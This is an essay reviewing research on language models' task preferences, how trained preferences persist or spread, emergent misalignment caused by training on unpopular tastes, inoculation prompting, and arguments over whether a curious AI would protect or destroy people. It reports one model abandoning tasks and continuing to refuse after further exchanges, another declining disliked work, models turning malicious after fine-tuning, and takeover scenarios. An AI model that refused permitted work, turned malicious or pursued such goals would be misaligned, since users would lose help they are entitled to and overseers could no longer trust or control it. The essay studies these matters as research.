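In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports a much larger test of task preferences. Anthropic used 3,600 tasks, 3,170 of them modelled on real requests, and told the model to complete whichever of two tasks it preferred. It then calculated an Elo rating for each task from fifty rounds of these choices.

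The model ranked harmful requests last. Among other tasks, it tended to favour those that a language-model judge had rated as helpful or difficult, and its ratings had a higher correlation with difficulty than those of any other model tested. Difficult tasks in this set were usually also novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83).

The twenty highest-rated tasks included inventing worlds and languages. But Anthropic describes five of the top tasks in detail, and none involves inventing a world or a language. In one, a worried owner wants to understand an old dog's blood tests before phoning the vet. In another, an employee with evidence of misreporting in a drug trial is torn about whether to report it.

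Anthropic then changed the invention tasks to see what made them attractive. Mythos Preview liked inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as inventing languages. The language task lost much of its appeal when Anthropic reduced it to a simple vocabulary list. Anthropic concludes that the preference depends on a task's complexity and novelty, not its subject. That seems right about the subject, but a vocabulary list is both simpler and less original than a language, so this comparison can't show whether complexity or novelty matters.

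The researchers also found a feature inside the model, a recurring pattern in its internal activity, that responds to intellectual tasks with several parts. The feature's activity correlated with the tasks' Elo ratings at 0.47, so it statistically accounts for about 22% of the variation in them (0.47 squared). The feature may not influence the model's choices, since a pattern that only registers complexity would also correlate with a preference for complex tasks. Researchers could test this by strengthening or suppressing the feature and having the model choose again.

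The card prints Mythos Preview's reasoning for choosing to design an immersive art experience about how a non-human animal senses the world rather than a low-cost water filter. The model acknowledged that the filter was "more useful" but called the art "genuinely captivating", and it referred to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote an essay on what it is like to be a bat.

One example can't show how often the model makes such choices, but another result is consistent with it. When Anthropic reworded the question, for instance by asking which task would be most enjoyable, the new ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.73 to 0.89. When Anthropic asked which task would be most helpful, the correlation fell to 0.48. The model often dismissed practical tasks on the grounds that good resources already existed or the solution was obvious.

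### From one Claude model to the next

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. The table combines the two cards' summaries of each model's twenty highest-rated tasks.

| Model | Themes among the highest-rated tasks |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Ethical dilemmas; debugging; proofs and other rigorous work |
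| Opus 4.6 | Urgent practical help; invented worlds; expert explanations |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Ethical dilemmas; urgent debugging; creative tasks such as writing a villanelle |
| Mythos Preview | Ethical and personal dilemmas; AI introspection; invented worlds and languages |
| Opus 4.7 | AI alignment and introspection; hard debugging and proofs; urgent creative and technical work |
| Opus 4.8 | Urgent debugging; mathematics and statistics; technical explanations |
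| Mythos 5 | Stories, invented worlds and languages; urgent technical work; AI alignment and introspection |

A liking for invented worlds is prominent in Mythos Preview, missing from the top tasks of Opus 4.8, and present again in Mythos 5, but an aversion to harmful requests appears in all seven models. Twenty tasks are only about 0.6% of the set, so small changes in the ratings could move a theme on or off these lists. Because these are separate models, the table can show that a preference recurs across models, but not that it lasted within any of them.

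In a more controlled test, Anthropic wrote families of tasks that varied in only one property, such as difficulty, and measured how often models chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. One such property, generativity, ranges from looking up information to inventing something new. The more inventive the task, the more often Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 chose it, across the whole scale. In every model, however, preference rose with difficulty only up to a point and then fell.

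This is better evidence of a liking for novelty than the vocabulary list, because difficulty and generativity gave different patterns. But it would be hard to vary invention alone, since asking a model to invent something usually gives it more freedom too.

Mythos 5's preferences clearly depend on more than creativity. One of its top-rated tasks comes from a game writer who needs a scene in which a hunted necromancer talks instead of fighting. Another comes from a web developer whose drop-down menu is stuck behind another part of the page the night before a client demonstration. Fixing the menu is hardly creative, but it is urgent and useful.

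### What models report and what they choose

Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, tested two earlier snapshots of Mythos Preview. According to its summary in Anthropic's card, the model was fairly consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

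Anthropic's own results look much more consistent. One of its rewordings left out the instruction to complete the chosen task, and the ratings still had a correlation of at least 0.73 with the standard ones. Harmful tasks could explain part of the difference, because models rate them lowest under almost any wording. Suppose one task in ten is harmful and the harmful tasks average four standard deviations below the rest in both sets of ratings. If the correlation within each group is only 0.3, the correlation across all tasks is still about 0.71. A high overall correlation can therefore hide a weak one among the harmless tasks, which are the ones relevant to aesthetic preference.

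That can't explain everything, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview chose difficult tasks even when only the difficulty varied, while Eleos found no tendency to choose complex ones. The snapshots may have differed from the final model, or the two groups may have used quite different tasks. Until someone runs both tests on the same model, Mythos Preview's preference for creative work is less certain than Anthropic's results alone suggest.

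Even choices that commit a model to a task may not be fully consistent with each other. According to Wang and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

Eleos found one case where a reported dislike affected behaviour. A snapshot listed "corporate positivity-speak" as a kind of writing it did reluctantly. Mythos Preview wrote it without protest when instructed to. When told that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones.

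Some Anthropic staff, by contrast, reported that Mythos Preview occasionally gave up on a task, called it too difficult, and kept refusing after several further exchanges. Anthropic thinks these may be more than isolated incidents. They seem to conflict with a preference for difficult work, although a model could like choosing hard problems and still abandon one after repeated failure.

### Preferred outcomes as a reward for good writing

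A model that cares about an outcome might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average, so the preferences were highly consistent.

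The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. Each task had one version with an outcome the model had ranked high and another with an outcome it had ranked low. Three language-model judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
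|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against no such urging | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to quality, and the interval around the estimate was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is probably small. Quality also did not rise with the size of the gap between the two outcomes. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Urging the model to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

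The models may not have found the offer believable. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter says it is hard to keep an essay task realistic while putting human lives at stake, and a reply agrees. But the harmful outcomes were presented in a similar competition prompt and did lower essay quality. Training against harmful requests could explain that even if the models didn't believe in the sponsor.

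The study also offered rewards that had little to do with the writing. Many people who care about pandas would write no better for a panda charity, but someone who loves sonnets may take more trouble over a sonnet than over an incident report. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether a model does better on tasks it likes, which is the relevant question for creative work.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. When a user later asked where to donate, every model's advice closely followed its own ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse to give advice when the options included recipients they ranked low.

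The models' preferences hardly affected their performance on assigned work. The researchers told models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a given recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

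Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a model's preferences once it has a task, or that the preferences may be shallow associations, enough to rank options but not to change how the model does its work. The first explanation fits what Eleos saw with corporate writing, where the dislike appeared only after the researchers removed the reason to be helpful. If it is right, a preference for creative work would show mainly when a user lets the model choose.

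The gap between preference and behaviour extends beyond writing and charity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict the outcomes of their choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received.

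Researchers could test whether models try harder on work they like by comparing two models with different tastes. Suppose model A prefers writing about bridges and model B about birds. Both would write about both subjects, and judges would compare the results. If liking a subject improves the work, A should do better against B on bridges than on birds. This comparison would cancel out any overall difference in skill between the models or in difficulty between the subjects. But each model might prefer the subject it already writes about best, so the researchers would also need to check whether the difference between subjects shrank when they urged both models to try hard.

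### Where the preferences come from

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies sell AI to do tedious work, so they have little reason to want a model that avoids it. Post-training rewards models for answering real people's questions, yet the models preferred the leisure questions. In a third experiment, with tasks from 44 occupations, the models favoured scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, for no obvious reason.

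Base models may learn these preferences from human-written text, even if no developer planned them. Many people complain about tedious work such as data entry and would rather do creative work such as writing a novel. A model that imitates people well should pick up some of that attitude, and a more capable model may imitate it better, which would fit the finding that aversion to tedium rises with ability. Wang and colleagues had no access to the base versions of their models, so they could not check whether the preferences existed before post-training.

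Anthropic also set out to give Claude a character. It describes the values and behaviour it wants in a document called Claude's constitution, which it uses at several stages of training. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's behaviour and reports about itself closely matched the constitution's section on Claude's nature. The model described its identity as a pattern of values, particularly curiosity, honesty and care. Training toward a curious character could lead a model to prefer inventing a language to writing a vocabulary list, even if no one rewarded it for inventing languages. Anthropic would then have intended the curiosity but not the particular preference.

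Two facts suggest that the constitution is not the whole explanation. Recent Claude models endorse it to a similar degree, but Opus 4.8's favourite tasks were technical, while Mythos 5's included stories and invented worlds. Models from other companies, which were not trained on Claude's constitution, also liked leisure questions.

Reinforcement learning may also contribute. One common method compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average for a group of attempts, so the model learns from a task only if the scores differ. Tasks it always solves or always fails have no effect, and most of the learning comes from tasks that are hard but possible. That could produce the preference Anthropic observed, which rises with difficulty but drops for the hardest tasks. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the two Mythos models' liking for invention has no such limit.

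Anthropic says it is uncertain how these preferences arise. It also cautions that an attraction to challenge and novelty may seem appealing partly because people would see it as healthy in a human.

Giving the same choices to a base model and to snapshots from each later training stage would narrow down the cause of tedium aversion. Anthropic has already interviewed the base version of Mythos 5 and three later snapshots about their training. The base model's replies sometimes drifted into unrelated text, so researchers would probably have to infer its preferences from the probabilities it gives to each option. If the base model already showed the aversion, the most likely source would be imitation of human writing. If the aversion appeared only after a particular stage of post-training, developers could repeat that stage with different data or rewards and see whether it came back.

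## Whether a trained preference survives later training and stays confined

If a developer trains a model to prefer stories written as council minutes, later training may erase that preference. The original training may also have changed more than the model's taste in stories. Experiments have tested both possibilities, but the best evidence on whether trained preferences survive comes from social opinions and investment choices rather than art.

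### Opinions that later training keeps or overwrites

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group's answers to give the models leanings of different strengths.

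Every model first learned from example answers. Some stopped there, while others went on to preference training on ranked pairs, reinforcement learning, or both in either order, making five training paths in total. On questions covered by the training, all five paths made models more one-sided than their data. For instance, if 70% of the examples matched the Democrats' answer, the model would give the Democrats' answer more than 70% of the time.

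The researchers then tried to remove the political leanings by further training eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, on new mixtures of answers. A second round of training on example answers largely overwrote the old leaning, and a roughly even mixture brought all eleven versions close to neutral. Preference training on an even mixture left each version near where it had started. When the training sequence included reinforcement learning, some versions never reached neutral, whatever the mixture.

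The mathematics of the methods explains much of this. Training on examples pushes a model toward the proportions in the data, whatever proportions it started with. Preference training, at its optimum, multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(score/β), where β is the penalty weight. The same factor governs narrowing. If the pairs are split evenly between two answers, both answers get the same score and the old proportions remain. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and β is 0.25. About 68% of the pairs would have to favour the other answer to bring the model back to even odds.

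Reinforcement learning stalls when every attempt gets the same score. A model that gives the same answer 99% of the time will give it eight times in a row about 92% of the time.

### Pressure from prompts and from changed weights

Two models can have the same leaning, but it may be easier to change in one than in the other. Liu and colleagues tested this with five interventions. Three left the model's parameters unchanged: telling it that some source endorsed the opposing answer, ordering it to ignore earlier instructions and pick that answer, and adding a pattern to its internal activity that favoured the other group. The other two changed the parameters, either by shrinking the changes made in the last training stage or by training the model further on the opposing answers.

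The flip rate is the share of answers matching a model's favoured group that changed to match the opposing group. The table shows average flip rates for Llama models with two training stages under three of the interventions.

| Leaning after first stage → after last stage | Ordered to switch | Last stage's changes shrunk | Trained on opposing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 58% | 7% | 27% |
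| Neutral → Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Neutral → Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Democratic → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first-stage leaning largely determines how well a model resists prompts to switch sides. The table mostly supports this, though models that went from neutral to Republican flipped less often than those that were Democratic throughout. Surprisingly, models whose leaning had reversed almost never obeyed an order to switch, even though switching would have returned them to their original side. Perhaps a one-sided first stage teaches a model to answer the question regardless of what else is in the prompt, while an even mixture teaches it that either answer is acceptable.

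When the parameters changed, by contrast, stability depended on whether later training had altered the first leaning. The method partly explains the high rates in the third column, because shrinking the stage that reversed a leaning should bring the old one back. Further training is a fairer test. In that test, the difference was only modest after two stages, but after three, models with reversed leanings flipped 62% to 83% of the time, compared with 25% to 28% for those that had kept the same clear leaning throughout.

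The study tested values through multiple-choice answers and did not test taste. The arithmetic of the training methods should carry over to taste, since it doesn't depend on what the answers are about. If raters are evenly split over council minutes, preference training on their verdicts should leave an earlier liking for council minutes roughly unchanged. It is harder to predict how firm a taste would be, because a taste has to apply to stories the model has never seen, and the models' leanings were weaker on questions outside the training data. The later stages also always concerned the same opinions, so the results don't show whether a preference would survive months of training on something unrelated, such as code.

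### Setting a preference to a chosen value

A developer can also replace a preference deliberately. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They summarised each model's choices with the formula

value = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

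Both quantities are in percent, and β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse to some degree.

The researchers then retrained Llama 3.1 8B, whose original β was about 0.009, toward two target values, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of investments, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β should favour one over the other, and adjusted the model until its probabilities matched. On pairs it had not seen in training, the model's estimated β was 0.000087 for the first target and 0.00456 for the second.

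The change in β is large enough to reverse the choice between an investment returning 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returning 8% with a standard deviation of 30%. At a β of 0.0001, their values are about 4.99 and 7.90, so the riskier one is preferred. At 0.0045, they are about 4.44 and 3.66, so the safer one is preferred.

The paper's standard errors put both targets outside the 95% intervals around the estimates, although the paper states that they fall inside. The misses are small compared with how far the model moved. Training also made the model's choices between identical investments depend less on their position in the list, so it changed a bias that might look like a fixed trait of the model.

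This is good evidence that a narrow preference is easy to rewrite when someone can state the desired one exactly. It fits the finding that a second round of example answers overwrote opinions. However, Buchanan and Foster tested only single-token choices in one small model, and they didn't check whether the new preference survived further training. Nobody has a formula like theirs for good prose, so a developer would have to set a taste through examples or a learned judge, which are less precise.

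### Unpopular tastes and harmful answers

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, when they found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) noticed that misaligned models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating also tended to like art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike, and were more willing to say so. Woodruff then trained a model on odd tastes to see whether it became misaligned.

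The training data consisted of short exchanges about visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere. A user asked an open question about taste, and the assistant named something unpopular that it liked, such as out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. Woodruff picked some of the preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more and write the exchanges, without asking for anything harmful. The exchanges imitated settings such as casual chat, diaries and interviews, and their tone ranged from mild to deliberately controversial.

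After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the eight questions used in the original research. They include what the model would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

A control model trained on popular preferences, expressed in the same settings and with the same force, had a much lower misalignment rate, so training a model to have opinions about art doesn't by itself explain the effect. Woodruff also made longer versions of both datasets in which the assistant explained its taste, with either strong or mild wording. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment in the long, mildly worded version. The main results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

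*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in GPT-4.1 mini and the Qwen model, though it was smaller than in GPT-4.1. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) replicated the effect more independently by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 exchanges of this kind. Of the trained model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. Nearly a quarter of its 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count, which suggests that the training had also damaged the model in other ways.

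The exact rates mean little, because they depend on how the answers are judged. On the same answers from the Llama model, Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% by changing the language model that acted as judge, the way they read its scores, and whether a borderline score counted. They also didn't train a matching model on popular preferences. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, has pointed out that even harmless training can produce rates of 1% to 2% on these questions. The Llama result is probably above that level, but the gap is much smaller than Woodruff's 15.9% would suggest.

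### An unpleasant character, a hostile tone or strange data

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would have these tastes. It learned to imitate many kinds of writer during pretraining, and further training can make some of them more prominent. Suppose it starts with a 1% expectation that it should write as an unpleasant contrarian and 99% that it should write as a normal assistant. If each odd preference is three times as likely to come from the contrarian, five of them raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows how harmless statements could together make a harmful character more likely. Popular tastes would instead favor the normal assistant, which is consistent with the control result.

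Models can infer a character from tastes. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans says his team trained a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler. A liking for recorder solos, unlike those facts, doesn't identify a particular person.

Research on the inner workings of misaligned models also supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "misaligned persona" feature that controls the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on misaligned data strengthens features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned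 answers up to 62% of the time. The paper traced these features to web pages that included many stories about villains and domination. But the models were trained on misaligned data, so the link to odd tastes is indirect.

A second explanation is that the data have a hostile tone. One reader of Woodruff's post suggested that the model picks up edginess. Someone who smirks when naming a widely mocked band wants a reaction, while someone who is embarrassed to name it probably just likes the band. Woodruff's control and mild versions show that forceful wording alone can't explain the results, but they don't rule out provocation, because a flat declaration of love for out-of-tune recorders can sound like mockery even in mild words.

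The reader proposed experiments that would separate the two explanations. The assistant could admit its odd tastes sheepishly, or the user could ask for something the assistant likes and most people don't. The exchange could also be among people who share the taste, such as fans of funeral doom metal. If the model became misaligned even then, the tastes themselves would be the likely cause.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* tests tone more directly. Its author trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten to include swearing, with their content largely unchanged. The model became rude, and an automatic judge gave many of its answers very low scores. The author read the 75 lowest-scoring answers and found most of them crude, selfish or eccentric rather than malicious. Training on coarse language therefore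 seems to produce a coarse character more than a malicious one. The judge also marked down harmless answers for swearing, despite instructions to ignore tone, which is another reason to distrust automatic misalignment rates.

It is also possible that any sufficiently strange data weakens a model's safety training. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* trained GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct and harmless answers about excrement. The model occasionally gave harmful answers, such as advice to mix household cleaning products, and did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. The excrement answers were also about twice as surprising to the original model as the ordinary ones, so training had to change the model more. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because when a reader rewrote the answers in mystical language, they became slightly more surprising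 and the resulting model was less misaligned. Gupta and colleagues repeated the excrement experiment on Llama and got a misalignment rate of 4.5%, close to their rate for training on unpopular tastes.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data erodes a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a model can learn only the narrow harmful behaviour it is trained on, but that becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable and efficient solution. If the same holds for taste, an odd preference will tend to spread unless the developer confines it.

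A simpler possibility is that the model learned a rule to give the answer people like least. That rule would lead it to invite a dictator to dinner without malice. A reader suggested testing this with unpopular but well-meant opinions, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that had learned the rule should still give that opinion, while a malicious one might tell everyone to follow their passion.

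The inferred character has the most support of these explanations, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the misalignment rates alone can't settle which one is correct. As far as I know, no one has taken the obvious next step of looking for the villain features inside a model trained only on odd tastes.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting is a way to train one trait without another that comes with it. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to every training example, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

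The researchers' explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the training data a high probability. If a response has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 20% with it, the instruction lowers the training penalty (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) from 4.6 to 1.6. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so there is less pressure to change how the model behaves in general.

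For the unpopular tastes, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B. This is some evidence for the inferred character, because calling the assistant evil should help only if the model already associates the tastes with evil. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tried irrelevant instructions on this dataset. They did so for insecure code, where an instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had little effect.

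The inoculated models kept their odd taste. When Tan and colleagues offered eight choices, including *The Godfather* or *Sharknado*, sushi or escargot, and the smell of roses or sewage, the models chose the unpopular option much more often than the original model did. Most of these choices fell outside the five subjects in the training data, so the taste had spread to new subjects while the misalignment mostly had not. A developer of an adventurous writing model would want something close to this result. But the wording of the instruction matters, because one such as "You like unpopular art" would probably have suppressed the taste, just as naming Spanish suppressed Spanish.

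Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated while learning to write insecure code became misaligned again when given some harmless instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions did not make the original model misaligned. A developer who inoculated a model against the side effects of an odd taste would therefore need to test it under many instructions, including ones that seem unrelated to the training.

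### Preferences that pass between models

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, which can also pass on the larger model's preferences. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion about the survey topics, but the smaller models still leaned toward their teachers' sides in every combination tested, including when teacher and student came from different developers.

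Something similar happens with likes and dislikes. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A second copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Inoculation prevented this when the instruction mentioned owls, even if it told the model to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not work.

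## Whether a drive toward novelty would serve human purposes

Even if training could give a model a lasting drive toward new work, people would not necessarily be better off. Writers on AI were arguing about this well before chat assistants existed. Some fear that powerful machines would lack this drive and make the future endlessly repetitive. Others hope that curiosity would lead a powerful machine to protect people, while their critics expect a purely curious machine to be dangerous.

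### The argument from boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the first fear in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He argues that boredom evolved because it made people explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a cognitive science paper, gives a similar account of how people came to value new information.

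A machine could explore without wanting novelty. Yudkowsky imagines one that wants only paperclips. It would look for better ways to make them until further thought brought hardly any improvement, and then keep using the best method it had found.

A small example shows how this works. A system has to write 1,000 stories and wants the highest total quality. Each form of story has a fixed quality, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the system learns it by using the form once. A new form brings 50 points on average, so trying one usually means a worse story now, but a better form would improve every later story. If the best form so far scores b, and m stories will remain after the next one, a new form is worth trying only when

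m × (100 − b)² / 200 > b − 50

At the start, this means the system should stop exploring once it finds a form that scores about 97. That takes about 32 tries on average, and the system then writes the other 968 stories in the same form. The share of stories that try a new form shrinks as the total grows. With a million stories to write, the system would try about 1,000 forms, or 0.1% of the total.

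The result depends on quality having an upper limit. If it has none, and each doubling of the score makes a form four times rarer, the best policy explores for about 40% of the stories on average, whether there are a thousand or a million. Yudkowsky's prediction relies on diminishing returns, which seem likely for paperclips but are less certain for mathematics or fiction.

The example also leaves out the readers. If they tire of stories written as council minutes, they will value the hundredth less than the first, and a system that serves them should vary its stories even if it never gets bored itself. But a model will learn to do this only if its training reward accounts for repetition, which the score from LitBench's judge did not.

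Simply rewarding novelty would lower the quality of the work. In the example, a bonus of more than 50 points for every new form would keep the system exploring forever, but average quality would fall from about 97 to 50. Human boredom is more selective. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that interest in something repetitive can return after a break, so people can rotate among their favourites.

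Yudkowsky adds that people don't want to be bored with breathing or thinking, and that changing the colour of a few pixels doesn't make an old video game new. A developer would therefore have to decide which differences count as novel. A model rewarded for any difference in wording could earn the reward by changing only Elara's name in each story.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that many people happily succeed in the same way year after year and want new things mainly as signs of status. Another reader mentioned people who enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. These are fair points about how much people differ, but they give no reason to expect machines to want novelty.

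Competition might give AI systems a reason to seek novelty. Parrots and dogs, which have to learn in changing surroundings, get bored, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. Machines that had to keep up with rivals might likewise never stop exploring. But competition would favour whatever exploration helped them win, which might have little to do with the art or science people care about.

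Later in January 2009, Yudkowsky used boredom to argue more broadly that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the minds shaping it lack just one human value. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. This worry is about a mind with complete control of the future, and a chat assistant that repeats itself does much less harm because its users can go elsewhere.

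In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine can estimate how useful information is likely to be without enjoying discovery. It could inspect an odd patch of soil because such checks have sometimes turned up something useful. They accept, however, that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

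Language models learn from human writing instead of starting with a single simple goal, and some already tend to choose inventive tasks. The boredom argument gives good reason to doubt that intelligence alone will produce a drive toward novelty, but it leaves open whether training could produce one.

### Whether a curious AI would protect people

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its AI as curious and truthful as possible. His reason was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting.

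Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that eliminating humanity would give an AI the resources for only a few more robots, and it would never find out how humanity might have developed. Patel replied that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that understanding requires variety as well as numbers, so more copies of the same robot would add little. That doesn't fully answer Patel, who then suggested a million different kinds of robot.

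Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose theory of curiosity rewards compression progress, expects AIs' curiosity to protect humans only temporarily. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us" until they understand life and civilisation. After that, he expects them to care more about other AIs and move into space, where there is far more sunlight. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that AIs would lose interest in humans as anyone does in things they understand. His theory implies this, because the reward stops when there are no more patterns to find.

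For the later period, Schmidhuber relies on AIs having no reason to fight people. He points out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet plenty of frogs survive. He also admits that people have accidentally wiped out many species, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

Scott Alexander answered Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. Researchers have also built colonies of contented rats, but after learning what happened, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He suggests that a curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group.

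An AI would not need many people to study human behaviour. A random survey of 1,000 people can estimate a percentage to within about three points, so that research would give it little reason to keep all eight billion. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI interested in history might keep only records of people.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection with Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, and repeats it with Soares in *Taking the AI's Perspective*. An AI that wanted only to find simple explanations could build its own pseudorandom digit generators and then reveal the seeds to itself.

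An AI rewarded only for compression would do better to build pseudorandom number generators than to support novelists. A million digits from such a generator take about 3.3 million bits to describe without the seed, but perhaps only a few thousand with it. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 600,000 characters, and a reader with a very good model of English might need about one bit to encode each. Even if that reader came to understand the novel perfectly, the saving could be no more than about 600,000 bits.

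These objections are very strong against curiosity as an AI's only goal, but weaker if it is one goal among several. Extinction is irreversible and would destroy information, so curiosity could give an AI that already cared about people one more reason to keep them alive. Alexander also thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as its safety didn't depend on that goal alone.

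Even then, developers would have to train the right kind of curiosity. Alexander imagines an AI that explores jungles and distant moons during training. It seems to have learned what its developers wanted, but it has actually learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because empty space is easy to know completely. The video-game agent that went to the end of the level instead of the coin had also learned the wrong goal.

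### Agents that want only knowledge

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds of idealised agent whose only goal is knowledge, both introduced by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. One seeks surprise and the other seeks information gain. Random noise distracts the surprise-seeker, as it does simpler systems that seek surprise. Neither agent has to balance exploring against exploiting, so neither would settle into Yudkowsky's endless paperclip routine.

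According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents eventually do as well as possible, by their own measures, in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run them exactly, because they consider every such world.

Information-seeking agents are attractive mainly because they have less reason than reward-seeking agents to deceive themselves. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this kind of self-deception. Suppose an agent can place a screen in front of its own camera and choose what the screen shows. An agent rewarded for seeing a high score can display one. An information-seeking agent learns nothing from a picture it chose, so it has a reason to leave the camera uncovered. A surprise-seeking agent is less safe, since it might fill the screen with random static.

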